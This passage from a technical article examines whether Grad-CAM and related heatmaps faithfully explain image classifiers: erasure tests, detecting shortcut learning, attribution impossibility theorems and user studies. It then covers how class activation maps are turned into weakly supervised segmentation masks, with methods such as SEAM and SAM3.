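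The network matters too. Göller, Amjad and colleagues tested whether explanations become more faithful as a network gets better at its task (*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, 2026). They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes and saved each network at ten stages of training. This gave 90 model states, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. For each state they examined Grad-CAM and CRAFT, which breaks a network's activations down into recurring visual concepts.

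The tests of Grad-CAM used faithfulness correlation, which compares the heat in randomly chosen parts of the image with the change in the prediction when those parts are removed. This measure showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three network designs. The tests of CRAFT also removed the most important concepts first, with and without retraining. The scores from these two removal tests rose with accuracy for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but not for VGG16.

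Göller and colleagues summarise this by saying that more complex networks have more faithful explanations, particularly as accuracy increases. Their evidence comes only from CRAFT, so the claim should not be applied to Grad-CAM. Even for CRAFT, part of the rise in scores may follow automatically from higher accuracy. The scores measure how far performance falls, and a network that is right 80% of the time has further to fall than one that is right 10% of the time. This cannot be the whole explanation, since VGG16's scores stayed low as it improved.

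Grad-CAM's lack of a trend is easier to interpret for ResNet50, whose unprocessed map matches the class score at every stage of training. Variation in the correlation must therefore come from something else, such as the wide receptive fields or the network's response to the erased patches.

### Using erasure well

Erasure tests work best for checking a specific region in one image, or in a set of similar images, rather than for scoring a heatmap overall. Researchers can use the heatmap to choose which region to erase, then base their conclusion on the network's response.

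For the sign-language network, the obvious test is to erase the hand. Let $S(x \setminus R)$ be the class score after erasing region $R$, and let $R_1, \dots, R_n$ be patches of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture. The extra effect of erasing $R$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(x \setminus R_j) - S(x \setminus R).$$

The formula omits the intact image's score because it would appear in both terms and cancel. If the average score is 8 with patches on the wall and 3 with the hand covered, the extra effect of covering the hand is 5. The mammogram study *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* measures reliance in the same way. The match is never perfect, because a grey patch may stand out more against a hand than against a grey wall. The result should therefore hold for several fills.

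The next test is to erase the background and keep the hand. If the score holds when the background is erased but falls when the hand is erased, there is good evidence that the network relies on the hand for these images, and that evidence does not depend on the heatmap. If the score falls in both cases, either the network uses both regions or removing so much of the image disrupts its output. An erasure that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that has a large effect, because another part of the image may contain the same information.

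If tests with several fills repeatedly show a greater extra effect from erasing a cool region than from erasing the hottest one, the heatmap is a bad guide to what would happen if those parts of the picture were missing. It may still be accurate for the cells of the last feature maps.

Comparing explanation methods is reasonable if they explain the same class of the same network, their maps are about equally smooth, and their scores differ by more than changing the fill would change them. It is better still to use images that look normal after something is removed. *ConEx* (2026) does this with FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds from which researchers can remove the whole beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail. A bird drawn without a tail has no hole for the network to react to, so the change in the score is much easier to attribute to the tail.

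## Can heatmaps reveal that a network relies on the wrong thing?

Erasing a region tests whether a network relies on it, but someone first has to suspect that region. This is difficult when the network relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. An example is a hospital's watermark on the X-rays of its sickest patients. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so accuracy does little to reveal them. A heatmap might draw attention to the watermark before anyone suspects it, which is probably the best reason to make one.

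### Shortcuts that heatmaps have exposed

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each word. It was only 82% accurate on test images. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. They then added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same.

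The heatmaps helped here by suggesting where to look. The evidence of a learned gender stereotype also depended on the pattern of errors, since a highlighted face could also mean that the network was responding to glasses or a surgical mask. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) tried to measure bias on the same task from the Grad-CAM maps, but one of its measures greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased network when the explanations were imperfect.

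Medical classifiers have relied on shortcuts such as scanner types, text markers, chest drains and the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, 2025). In one well-known case, COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how each hospital took its X-rays instead of signs of disease (cited in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, 2026). *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) lists this as one of the cases in which explanations helped to identify the shortcut. According to *RoentMod* (2025), heatmaps have identified visible shortcuts in diagnostic networks, but experts have to look through large sets of maps to find them.

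*ViG-Bias* (2024) provides more systematic evidence. It reports that when the training data contain misleading cues, the Grad-CAM maps of ordinarily trained networks tend to highlight them. It also uses the maps to guide an automated search for bias.

The individual cases show that heatmaps can expose a shortcut, but not how often they miss one, because researchers usually have nothing to report when a network relies on a shortcut and its heatmaps look fine.

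### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Researchers can measure how often heatmaps miss a shortcut by planting one in the training images and checking whether the maps show it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a simple example. It trains a small network to tell cats from cars, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every training image of a car. It then records how often the hottest point of the map falls inside that square:

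| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

When the square is present, both methods separate the two networks almost perfectly. The textbook takes the last row as a sign that Grad-CAM can detect the shortcut even in images that don't contain it. This is possible, because the network may check the corner and treat an empty one as evidence for "cat". But the result could also come from the software. If nothing in a picture counts towards the class, the Grad-CAM map is blank after the ReLU, and a program that looks for the maximum of a blank grid normally returns the first cell, the top left one. Repeating the test with the square in another corner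 would show which explanation is right.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures. The network then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one such picture, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep and did not reveal the network's reliance on the square. The map may still have been faithful, if the network found its remaining evidence for "cow" in the animal's body, but a map of the evidence in a picture cannot show the effect of a missing square.

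Bacha and George found the cause by identifying the training images that had most influenced the prediction. To do this, they compared the changes to the network's weights that training on each of these images would produce with those that training on the test image would produce. They then computed which pixels in the most influential images the influence depended on. Those images showed sheep with the square, and their influence depended largely on the square's pixels.

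### A stricter test

Planting a shortcut does not guarantee that the network uses it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues raise this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) to earlier benchmarks, including the one in Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019). If the object and the background both predict the label, a network can ignore either one, so a map that leaves out the planted cue may be correct.

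They made the original images useless for predicting the label by taking photographs of two similar bird species and assigning the labels by coin flip. They then altered every image with the positive label in one of five ways: a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration would be right only about half the time, so one that is right 95% of the time must be using it.

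For each map they calculated the share of the attribution that fell inside the region $F$ where the alteration could appear. With $s_i$ as the map's value at pixel $i$, this is

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

The share of the map's heat inside the region should be close to 1, while for a map that spreads its heat at random it would be the fraction of the image that the region covers. The region includes places where a watermark might have been, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other label.

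They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks and tested five methods on the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy. No method consistently scored close to 1. The best was SHAP, which is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. As a network's accuracy rose during training, it must have relied more and more on the altered region, but the maps usually did not shift towards that region. Most methods did better when the evidence was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one.

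Grad-CAM was one of the five methods, and on this network it gives the same map as the original CAM. Zhou, Booth and colleagues plot its results without reporting an average. Its share did not consistently approach 1 either, but that standard is harsh for a class activation map. For images of this size, the last feature maps of a ResNet-34 have 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and interpolation spreads the heat further. Even if only the right cells were hot, much of the heat would fall outside a narrow stripe. A low share therefore doesn't always mean that a reader would miss the stripe.

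They recommend that, before analysing a real network, researchers train a similar one that must use a known cue and check that the chosen method highlights it. This is good advice for class activation maps too, because the test also shows how small a cue their coarse grid can pick up.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in these experiments knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations would help an engineer who didn't know about the shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

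To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class, and as sound only if fewer than 10% did so for every cue. This check can be run without a heatmap, but only if the cue is already known.

They compared the maps by SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure. The table shows how closely the maps of images with the tag resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The first figure in each cell is for networks that relied on the tag, and the second is for networks that ignored it:

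| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude that the methods can confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects but are prone to false alarms. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient even gave the higher score to the networks that ignored the tag. However, the measure may exaggerate the problem. The ideal map is blank except at the tag, so any mostly blank map will resemble it, whether or not it highlights the tag.

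For the blurred background, the corresponding scores for the flawed networks were only 0.13 to 0.35. But another table in the same paper gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

To imitate an engineer who doesn't know the cue, the researchers compared the maps of flawed and sound networks on images without it. For the tag, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, but separately trained networks may have different maps anyway, and an engineer usually has only one network. The researchers conclude that the maps do not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. For a visible cue, they advise computing the map on images that contain it, for the class it predicts.

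*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to evaluate explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did not test a class activation map, so their figures do not apply directly to Grad-CAM. But their advice about which images to use should still apply, because no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

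### Looking across many maps

Shortcuts are also hard to spot when they are rare or move around. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that maps may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even if the network consistently uses it. Its method divides images into meaningful segments and tabulates the average heat in each, so a watermark that appears in different corners would still be one entry in the table. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) clusters relevance scores instead of using class activation maps. In a ResNet-50 for images of the digestive tract, it found a group of predictions that depended on a planted timestamp.

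Achara and colleagues compare three networks: the one under examination, one trained for the same task on data balanced by a sensitive attribute such as sex, and one that predicts the attribute itself. For each network, they rank the regions of every image by average heat and take each region's median rank over the test set. If the examined network's ranking resembles the attribute classifier's more than the balanced network's does, the examined network may be using the attribute as a shortcut. In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the method's measures varied with how strongly the attribute and the label were correlated in the training data.

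This can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in a single map, even one that people can't see in the original images. But the evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. In a chest X-ray, a sex classifier may respond to breast tissue over the lower lungs, which is also where fluid from a pleural effusion collects, so two networks could rank the same regions highest for different reasons.

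### Where, but not what

A class activation map cannot separate these reasons because each cell's value is a sum over the feature maps, $\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$, which does not record which feature maps contributed. Suppose that one filter responds to the shape of an ear and another to the texture of fur, with weights of 2 and 1. An ear response of 3 with no fur response gives the cell a value of 6, and so does a fur response of 6 with no ear response. The cell looks the same in both heatmaps. When shape, texture and colour occur in the same place, finding out which the network uses requires changing one of them and leaving the others alone.

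Some cues have no particular location in an image. Suppose all the photographs of one class have a warm colour cast, and a network with pooling has learned to use it. One filter responds to the warm tint with a value of 1 in each of the 49 cells and has a weight of 5. Another responds to the object with a value of 28 in a single cell and has a weight of 1. The tint adds 5 points to the score and the object adds 28/49, or about 0.6, so the tint supplies about 90% of the evidence. But the map has a value of 33 in the object's cell and 5 everywhere else. After dividing by the maximum, the object's cell is at 1.0 and every other cell is at 0.15. A reader would see one red spot on the object against a cool background and conclude that the network works as intended. If the software also subtracts the minimum, the tint disappears from the map.

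The unprocessed map is exactly right in this example, but people look for the hottest region, and a cue spread evenly over the image never produces one.

Real tasks have cues like this. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* reports that detectors of AI-generated images rely on statistical traces in the texture of the whole picture instead of a compact object, and attributes its negative results for heatmaps to this. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) trained networks to recognise which dataset a chest X-ray came from. For some versions of the images, the Grad-CAM maps highlighted seemingly random anatomical structures, and the paper suggests that the networks were using brightness and texture. That is plausible, but a scattered map could also come from many small local cues. A better test would be to alter the brightness or texture of the whole image and measure the change in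 the score.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods cannot be relied on to answer questions such as "does the network react to this watermark?" The theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if its values $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output $f$ for the image $x$ and the average output over a set of baseline images $\mu$:

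$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one pixel, it gives each pixel the value it would give if that pixel's function were the whole output. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose that someone uses such values to decide whether the output reacts to small changes in a pixel. Sensitivity is the probability of saying "yes" when it does, and specificity is the probability of saying "no" when it doesn't, each for the least favourable network. If the networks under consideration are flexible enough, then

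$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the network and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

To see why, suppose an image has one pixel with value 1, and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$, the attribution is 1 whether the function is flat or steep near 1. If $f(0) = f(1)$, the attribution is 0 even if the function is steep near 1. The attribution depends only on the function's values at 0 and 1, but the question was how the function behaves near 1.

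The theorem concerns the worst case, so networks trained in practice might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did too on image data. These image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they are weak evidence about a watermark made of hundreds of pixels, although the theorem extends to groups of pixels.

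Class activation maps do not meet the theorem's conditions. The displayed heatmap is not complete, because its pixels no longer add up to a difference in the output after the ReLU, rescaling and enlargement. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) connects the maps to the game-theoretic values behind SHAP, but the displayed pixels still do not add up to such a difference. The theorem also assumes that the attribution depends only on the function the network computes, whereas two networks with identical probabilities can have different class activation maps.

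One could treat the values in the last feature maps as the inputs instead of the pixels. If only pooling and one layer of weights follow those maps, the contributions are complete and linear, with all-zero feature maps as the baseline. But the score is then a plain weighted sum of the inputs, and the theorem requires functions that can be nonlinear. The theorem doesn't apply to class activation maps in this case because the question is about cells instead of pixels, which is easier to answer. This is no evidence that the maps can be used to answer the question about the watermark.

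*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a later result with a computer-checked proof, applies more widely. It shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. If a watermark and a tumour always appear together, one training run may produce a network that relies on the watermark, and another an equally accurate network that relies on the tumour. To be right about both networks, a ranking has to change between them. Otherwise it must be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied. So for someone examining a single finished network, a change of ranking after retraining is not a fault in itself.

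Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the network many times on inputs altered to answer it. If a network is suspected of relying on a watermark, this means adding the watermark to some images and removing it from others, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did to identify their flawed networks.

### Comparisons with radiologists' outlines

In medicine, researchers have often judged heatmaps by whether they match the area a doctor would mark. Two influential evaluations on chest X-rays, by Arun and colleagues in 2021 and Saporta and colleagues in 2022, found that heatmaps located abnormalities less well than networks built for that purpose or human experts did. Later work on other scans has found similar mismatches. For example, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map usually missed the pituitary tumours.

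A mismatch between a heatmap and the outline of an abnormality has two possible causes, which *AttributionLab* (2023) separates clearly. The network may use something other than the abnormality, in which case a faithful map should miss the outline, or it may use the abnormality while the map highlights something else. A good match is ambiguous too, because people tend to accept a map that confirms what they expected, even if the network used other features. These comparisons are good evidence that doctors should not use heatmaps to find the edges of a lesion, but they can't show whether the maps are faithful.

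Separating the two causes requires changing the abnormality itself. *RoentMod* uses synthetically modified chest X-rays to look for shortcuts. If adding a realistic abnormality barely changes the score, the network probably doesn't rely on it, whatever the heatmap shows. However, the edit must change nothing else, and *RoentMod* warns that some earlier image generators used for this add unwanted details.

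### Do heatmaps help people reject a flawed network?

Even a correct heatmap is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants saw the predictions of a dog breed classifier, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been told about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

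| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Flawed network, not told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a feature the user names, such as the tag. The flawed network's median rating fell below the midpoint only among participants who saw these scores and knew about possible shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led participants who didn't know about possible shortcuts to reject the network.

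The heatmaps still seem to have made participants more doubtful of the flawed network, but not doubtful enough to reject it. Among those who had not been told about shortcuts, the flawed network's median rating was 3 with heatmaps and 4 without, while the sound network got 4 either way. Reviewers this undecided would give a hospital little protection against adopting a flawed classifier.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues summarise other user studies whose results are also discouraging. In one large study of image tasks, heatmaps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did. In another, heatmaps improved people's understanding of a classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its answers on new images.

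The participants who rated the dog classifier saw SmoothGrad maps, which are made of scattered pixels. A compact Grad-CAM blob over a tag in the corner might be easier to notice. But if the shortcut were on the dog itself, such as a collar that only one breed wears in the training photographs, a blob there would probably reassure people because it would be on the dog.

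## How are heatmaps turned into segmentation masks, and does a good mask make a good explanation?

A heatmap that highlights the dog can falsely reassure someone checking a classifier, but it is what researchers want when they use class activation maps to outline dogs. Weakly supervised segmentation tries to produce outlines from lists of the objects in each photograph, because outlining every object in thousands of photographs by hand is slow and expensive, while listing them is cheap. Since 2016, most of these methods have started from class activation maps. Much of the work on improving the maps has therefore aimed at better outlines, and a map can improve as an outline while it gets worse as an explanation.

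### From labels to outlines

Chen and Sun (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Image-Level Labels*. Researchers first train a classifier on the image labels. A photograph may show both a dog and a chair, so the classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class instead of choosing one.

They then compute a map for each class on the image's list. Classes that aren't on the list get no map, which rules out many mistakes. They usually repeat this for several sizes of the image and for its mirror image, then resize and flip the maps back and combine them.

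The next step is to decide where the background begins. The classifier has no "background" class, so researchers divide each map by its maximum and give the background a fixed value, such as 0.2. Each pixel then goes to the class with the highest value, or to the background if no class exceeds that value. With a background value of 0.2, a dog's head at 1.0 and its flank at 0.3 become "dog", and grass at 0.1 becomes background.

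These masks have poor edges because the grid of cells is so coarse. One remedy is a conditional random field (CRF), which moves the edges towards places where the colour changes. If $p_i(y)$ is the probability of label $y$ at pixel $i$ according to the map, the CRF looks for the labels that minimise

$$-\sum_i \ln p_i(y_i) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,[y_i \neq y_j].$$

The bracket is 1 if two pixels have different labels and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_{ij}$ is near 1 for similar colours and near 0 for very different ones, so a boundary between similar colours adds a large penalty. Suppose a pixel on the flank has a probability of 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for background. Its only neighbour is a similar brown and is already labelled "dog", and $\lambda$ and $w$ are both 1. Labelling the pixel background gives a total penalty of 0.51 + 1 = 1.51, and labelling it "dog" gives 0.92, so it becomes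 part of the dog. But the same calculation would also add a brown fence behind the dog. Li and Boykov (2026) object in *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation* that CRFs can turn correct labels into wrong ones in this way.

Another remedy uses learned similarity instead of colour. A second network, AffinityNet, learns from the confident parts of the maps to predict whether two nearby pixels belong to the same object. A random walk then spreads heat from each pixel to those that resemble it. This step can matter more than the quality of the original map. In *Self-supervised Scale Equivariant Network for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the random walk raised the mIoU of ordinary maps on PASCAL VOC from 47.3% to 58.8%. Their own improvement to the maps, SSENet, raised it only to 49.8% before the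 random walk.

Finally, researchers train a standard segmentation network on the pseudo-masks as if people had drawn them. The trained network can then segment new photographs without labels or heatmaps. Some methods remove a stage by training the classifier and the segmentation network together.

### What the maps get wrong

Class activation maps used as segmentation masks commonly have two errors. They may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head, because that part is enough for the classifier to get the label right. They may also include things that often appear with the object, such as the tracks under a train or the water around a boat, because these are evidence for the label too. A map with either error may still accurately show what the classifier relied on.

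In the SSENet paper, Wang and colleagues observe that maps tend to cover too little of large objects and too much of the surroundings of small ones. A single threshold can't correct both errors. Suppose the flank of a large dog has a value of 0.15 and the grass around a small dog has a value of 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 loses the flank and keeps the grass. Lowering it to 0.1 recovers the flank, but removing the grass would require raising it above 0.4.

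The problem can arise even within one image. Choe and colleagues (2020) argued in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that image labels alone do not give enough information to locate objects. If tracks are stronger evidence for "train" than a plain carriage roof, a map that ranks regions by their evidence will score the tracks higher than the roof, so no threshold can include the roof and leave out the tracks. The missing information has to come from something besides the labels, such as colour edges, a pretrained model or outlines drawn by people.

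### SEAM and consistent maps

*Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced SEAM, an influential attempt to get more information from the images themselves, which was developed from SSENet. It starts from a difference between classification and segmentation. When a photograph of a dog is shrunk, the label "dog" should stay the same, so classification needs invariance, but the dog's outline should shrink with the photograph, so segmentation needs equivariance. People who train a segmentation network on true masks enforce equivariance automatically, because they resize the mask along with the image. Image labels don't provide this constraint, because the classifier pools its maps before predicting a label. It can therefore give the right label for both sizes even if the heat covers the whole dog in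 one and only the head in the other.

SEAM adds the constraint to the training loss. Let $M(x)$ be the maps of image $x$ and $g$ the rescaling. The equivariance loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ER} = \lVert g(M(x)) - M(g(x)) \rVert_1,$$

where the double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences. Two copies of the network with the same weights process the original and the rescaled image, and both must also classify it correctly.

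The method also revises each map by spreading heat between similar pixels, with a component called the pixel correlation module. With $f_i$ as the features at pixel $i$, the revised value is

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j \text{ReLU}(\cos(f_i, f_j))\, M_j}{\sum_j \text{ReLU}(\cos(f_i, f_j))}.$$

Suppose a dog's head, its flank and the grass have values of 1.0, 0.2 and 0, the head and flank have a similarity of 0.5, and neither resembles the grass. The revised value is (1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2)/1.5 = 0.73 for the head and (0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0)/1.5 = 0.47 for the flank. The grass stays at 0. After division by the maximum, the flank has risen from 0.2 to 0.64, high enough to pass almost any threshold.

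At first, Wang and colleagues required the revised maps of the two images to match each other, but the network soon labelled every pixel in an image as the same class. They therefore compared each revised map with the unrevised map of the other image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ECR} = \lVert g(R(x)) - M(g(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert g(M(x)) - R(g(x)) \rVert_1.$$

The total loss is the classification loss plus $\mathcal{L}_{ER}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{ECR}$. These are the results on the PASCAL VOC training images:

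| Version | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CAM | 47.43% |
| Ordinary CAM with a CRF | 52.40% |
| With the equivariance loss | 49.90% |
| With the equivariance loss and pixel correlation | 55.08% |
| Full SEAM, which also concentrates on the worst-matching 20% of pixels | 55.41% |
| Full SEAM with a CRF | 56.83% |

The equivariance loss alone added 2.5 points, and spreading heat between similar pixels added another 5.2. The CRF improved ordinary maps by 5.0 points but SEAM's by only 1.4, probably because SEAM already makes some of the same corrections.

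Ordinary training with a wider range of image sizes gave 46.72%, slightly worse than before, so the gain did not come simply from showing the network more sizes. Rescaling was the only transformation that mattered much. Adding flips gave 55.50%, adding shifts gave 55.23% and adding rotations lowered the result to 53.13%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps before and after the other transformations were already too similar for the network to learn much from them.

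Without SEAM, Grad-CAM scored 46.53% and Grad-CAM++ 47.37%, no better than ordinary CAM. This is unsurprising for Grad-CAM, because it matches CAM on networks that end in pooling, as this one does. The 0.9-point gap between the two must come from later processing or from using a different layer.

After refinement with AffinityNet, the final segmentation network reached 64.5% on the validation images and 65.7% on the test images, compared with 59.7% and 61.9% for the same procedure with ordinary maps. The test score was the best at the time for a method that used only image labels. SEAM beat the original AffinityNet method overall (64.5% against 61.7%) but was much worse for trains (58.2% against 68.1%) and boats (40.4% against 49.6%). Trains and boats have typical surroundings, and a consistency loss can't separate an object from something that always accompanies it. A map that covers both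 a train and its tracks is perfectly equivariant, because the tracks shrink with the train when the photograph shrinks.

SEAM's revised maps are also poor candidates for an explanation. The network computes the class score from the unrevised map $M$ and never uses the revised map $R$ for classification. In the example, the flank contributes the same amount to the score whether $R$ shows it at 0.64 or not at all.

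### Choosing settings with the answers in view

Wang and colleagues tried every background threshold and reported the best result, so that a map wouldn't score better just for having higher values overall. This is sensible for comparing maps, but finding the best threshold requires the true masks, which the method is supposed to work without.

Choe and colleagues found this problem throughout research on locating objects from image labels, where researchers had used human-drawn locations to choose their thresholds, settings and final networks. They proposed a fairer protocol, in which everyone may tune on a small set of annotated images separate from the test set. Under this protocol, five recent methods showed no major improvement over the original CAM. None of them matched a network trained directly on the few annotated images used for tuning.

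This weakens many claims that a new map locates objects better than CAM. It also limits what we can learn about explanations from such benchmarks, since some of the reported progress may have come from tuning.

### What the best methods use now

Results have improved a great deal since SEAM. The table gives mIoU on the validation images of PASCAL VOC and of COCO, a harder collection with 80 kinds of object:

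| Method | Main pretrained models | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM (2020) | ImageNet classifier | 64.5% | – |
| PCRE (2025) | Vision transformer | 75.5% | 47.2% |
| WeCLIP (2024) | CLIP | 76.4% | 47.1% |
| ExCEL (2025) | CLIP | 78.4% | 50.3% |
| DiCLIP (2026) | CLIP and a diffusion model | 78.8% | 48.7% |
| DS-CRF (2026) | DINOv3 and SAM | 81.1% | 56.5% |
| Yang and Gong (2024) | CLIP and SAM | 82.6% | 55.4% |
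| SAM3 given class names | SAM3 | 83.5% | 63.5% |
| TAG (2026) | SAM3 | 89.5% | 67.6% |

The figures come from the papers on SEAM, *DiCLIP* (2026), DS-CRF (Li and Boykov) and *TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The last two COCO results are not strictly comparable with the others because they use the 2017 validation set of 5,000 images, while the others use the 2014 set of about 40,000.

Much of the progress did not depend on CLIP or Segment Anything (SAM). PCRE uses neither and scores 11 points higher than SEAM on VOC. CLIP lets researchers make a map for any class they can describe in words. DINO models learn detailed features from images without labels. SAM, trained on over a billion masks, outlines objects without naming them.

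A common way to combine them is to give each SAM outline the label of the class whose map overlaps it most. This corrects the edges, but it can also magnify a mistake. If some of the heat for "train" spills onto the tracks, SAM may outline a whole stretch of track, and all of it becomes "train" with complete certainty. Li and Boykov therefore keep the two kinds of information separate during training. SAM's outlines tell the segmentation network where labels may change, and the map supplies uncertain labels. For a map's probabilities $y_c$ and the segmentation network's probabilities $\sigma_c$, the loss at one pixel is

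$$-\ln \sum_c y_c \sigma_c.$$

Suppose the map gives a piece of track a probability of 0.6 for "train" and 0.4 for background. If the segmentation network correctly predicts background with certainty, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. With the hard label "train" and the usual loss, the same prediction would have an infinite penalty.

In DS-CRF, hard labels gave 40.2% on VOC, uncertain labels with the usual loss gave 53.5%, and uncertain labels with the new loss gave 77.8%. (The 81.1% in the table also involves altering and enlarging the test images.) The comparison exaggerates the harm from hard labels because Li and Boykov kept the settings of the boundary term fixed. Other methods exceed 75% with hard labels.

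Li and Boykov still call their maps CAMs, and the formula is similar. The value for a patch is a weighted sum of its features, but the weights are numbers that represent the word "boat" instead of the class weights. The features and the word's numbers are first scaled to the same length. The network doesn't predict whether the picture contains a boat, because the image label already provides that information. The map shows only which patches best match the word, so there is no prediction for it to explain.

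SAM3, a newer model, accepts class names directly, so it doesn't need a map. Zhu and colleagues gave it the class names for VOC without training it on that dataset, and it outperformed all the CAM-based methods in the table. Its errors were mostly in naming objects rather than outlining them. For example, it outlined a cushion with 93.2% overlap but called it a pillow. Zhu and colleagues then used image labels to correct the naming, training 3.1 million added parameters and leaving SAM3 itself unchanged. In another version of this method, called TAG, a multimodal language model supplies the labels, so nobody has to annotate the new images. TAG can avoid human outlines only because SAM3 was already trained on large numbers of masks.

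*ModuSeg* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also does without CAMs. It uses a CLIP-based method to make rough masks of the training images, removes any class that isn't in the image's label list, trims the edges and stores the average features of each region. For a new photograph, one model proposes outlines, and each outline gets the most common label among the stored regions most similar to it.

So CAMs are no longer necessary for the highest scores on everyday photographs. In 2026, He and colleagues still described them as the usual starting point for weakly supervised methods. CAMs may remain useful for images unlike those the large models were trained on. On aerial photographs, SAM3 without adaptation scored about 19% on a combined measure of naming and outlining objects, compared with 44% after training on image labels. Federici and colleagues still used CAMs with erasing for storms in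 radar images.

The move away from CAMs for segmentation makes it easier to see that segmenting an object is different from explaining a classifier's output. SAM3 can outline a dog almost perfectly, but its outline contains no information about why another network classified the image as "dog".

### Better overlap from a less faithful map

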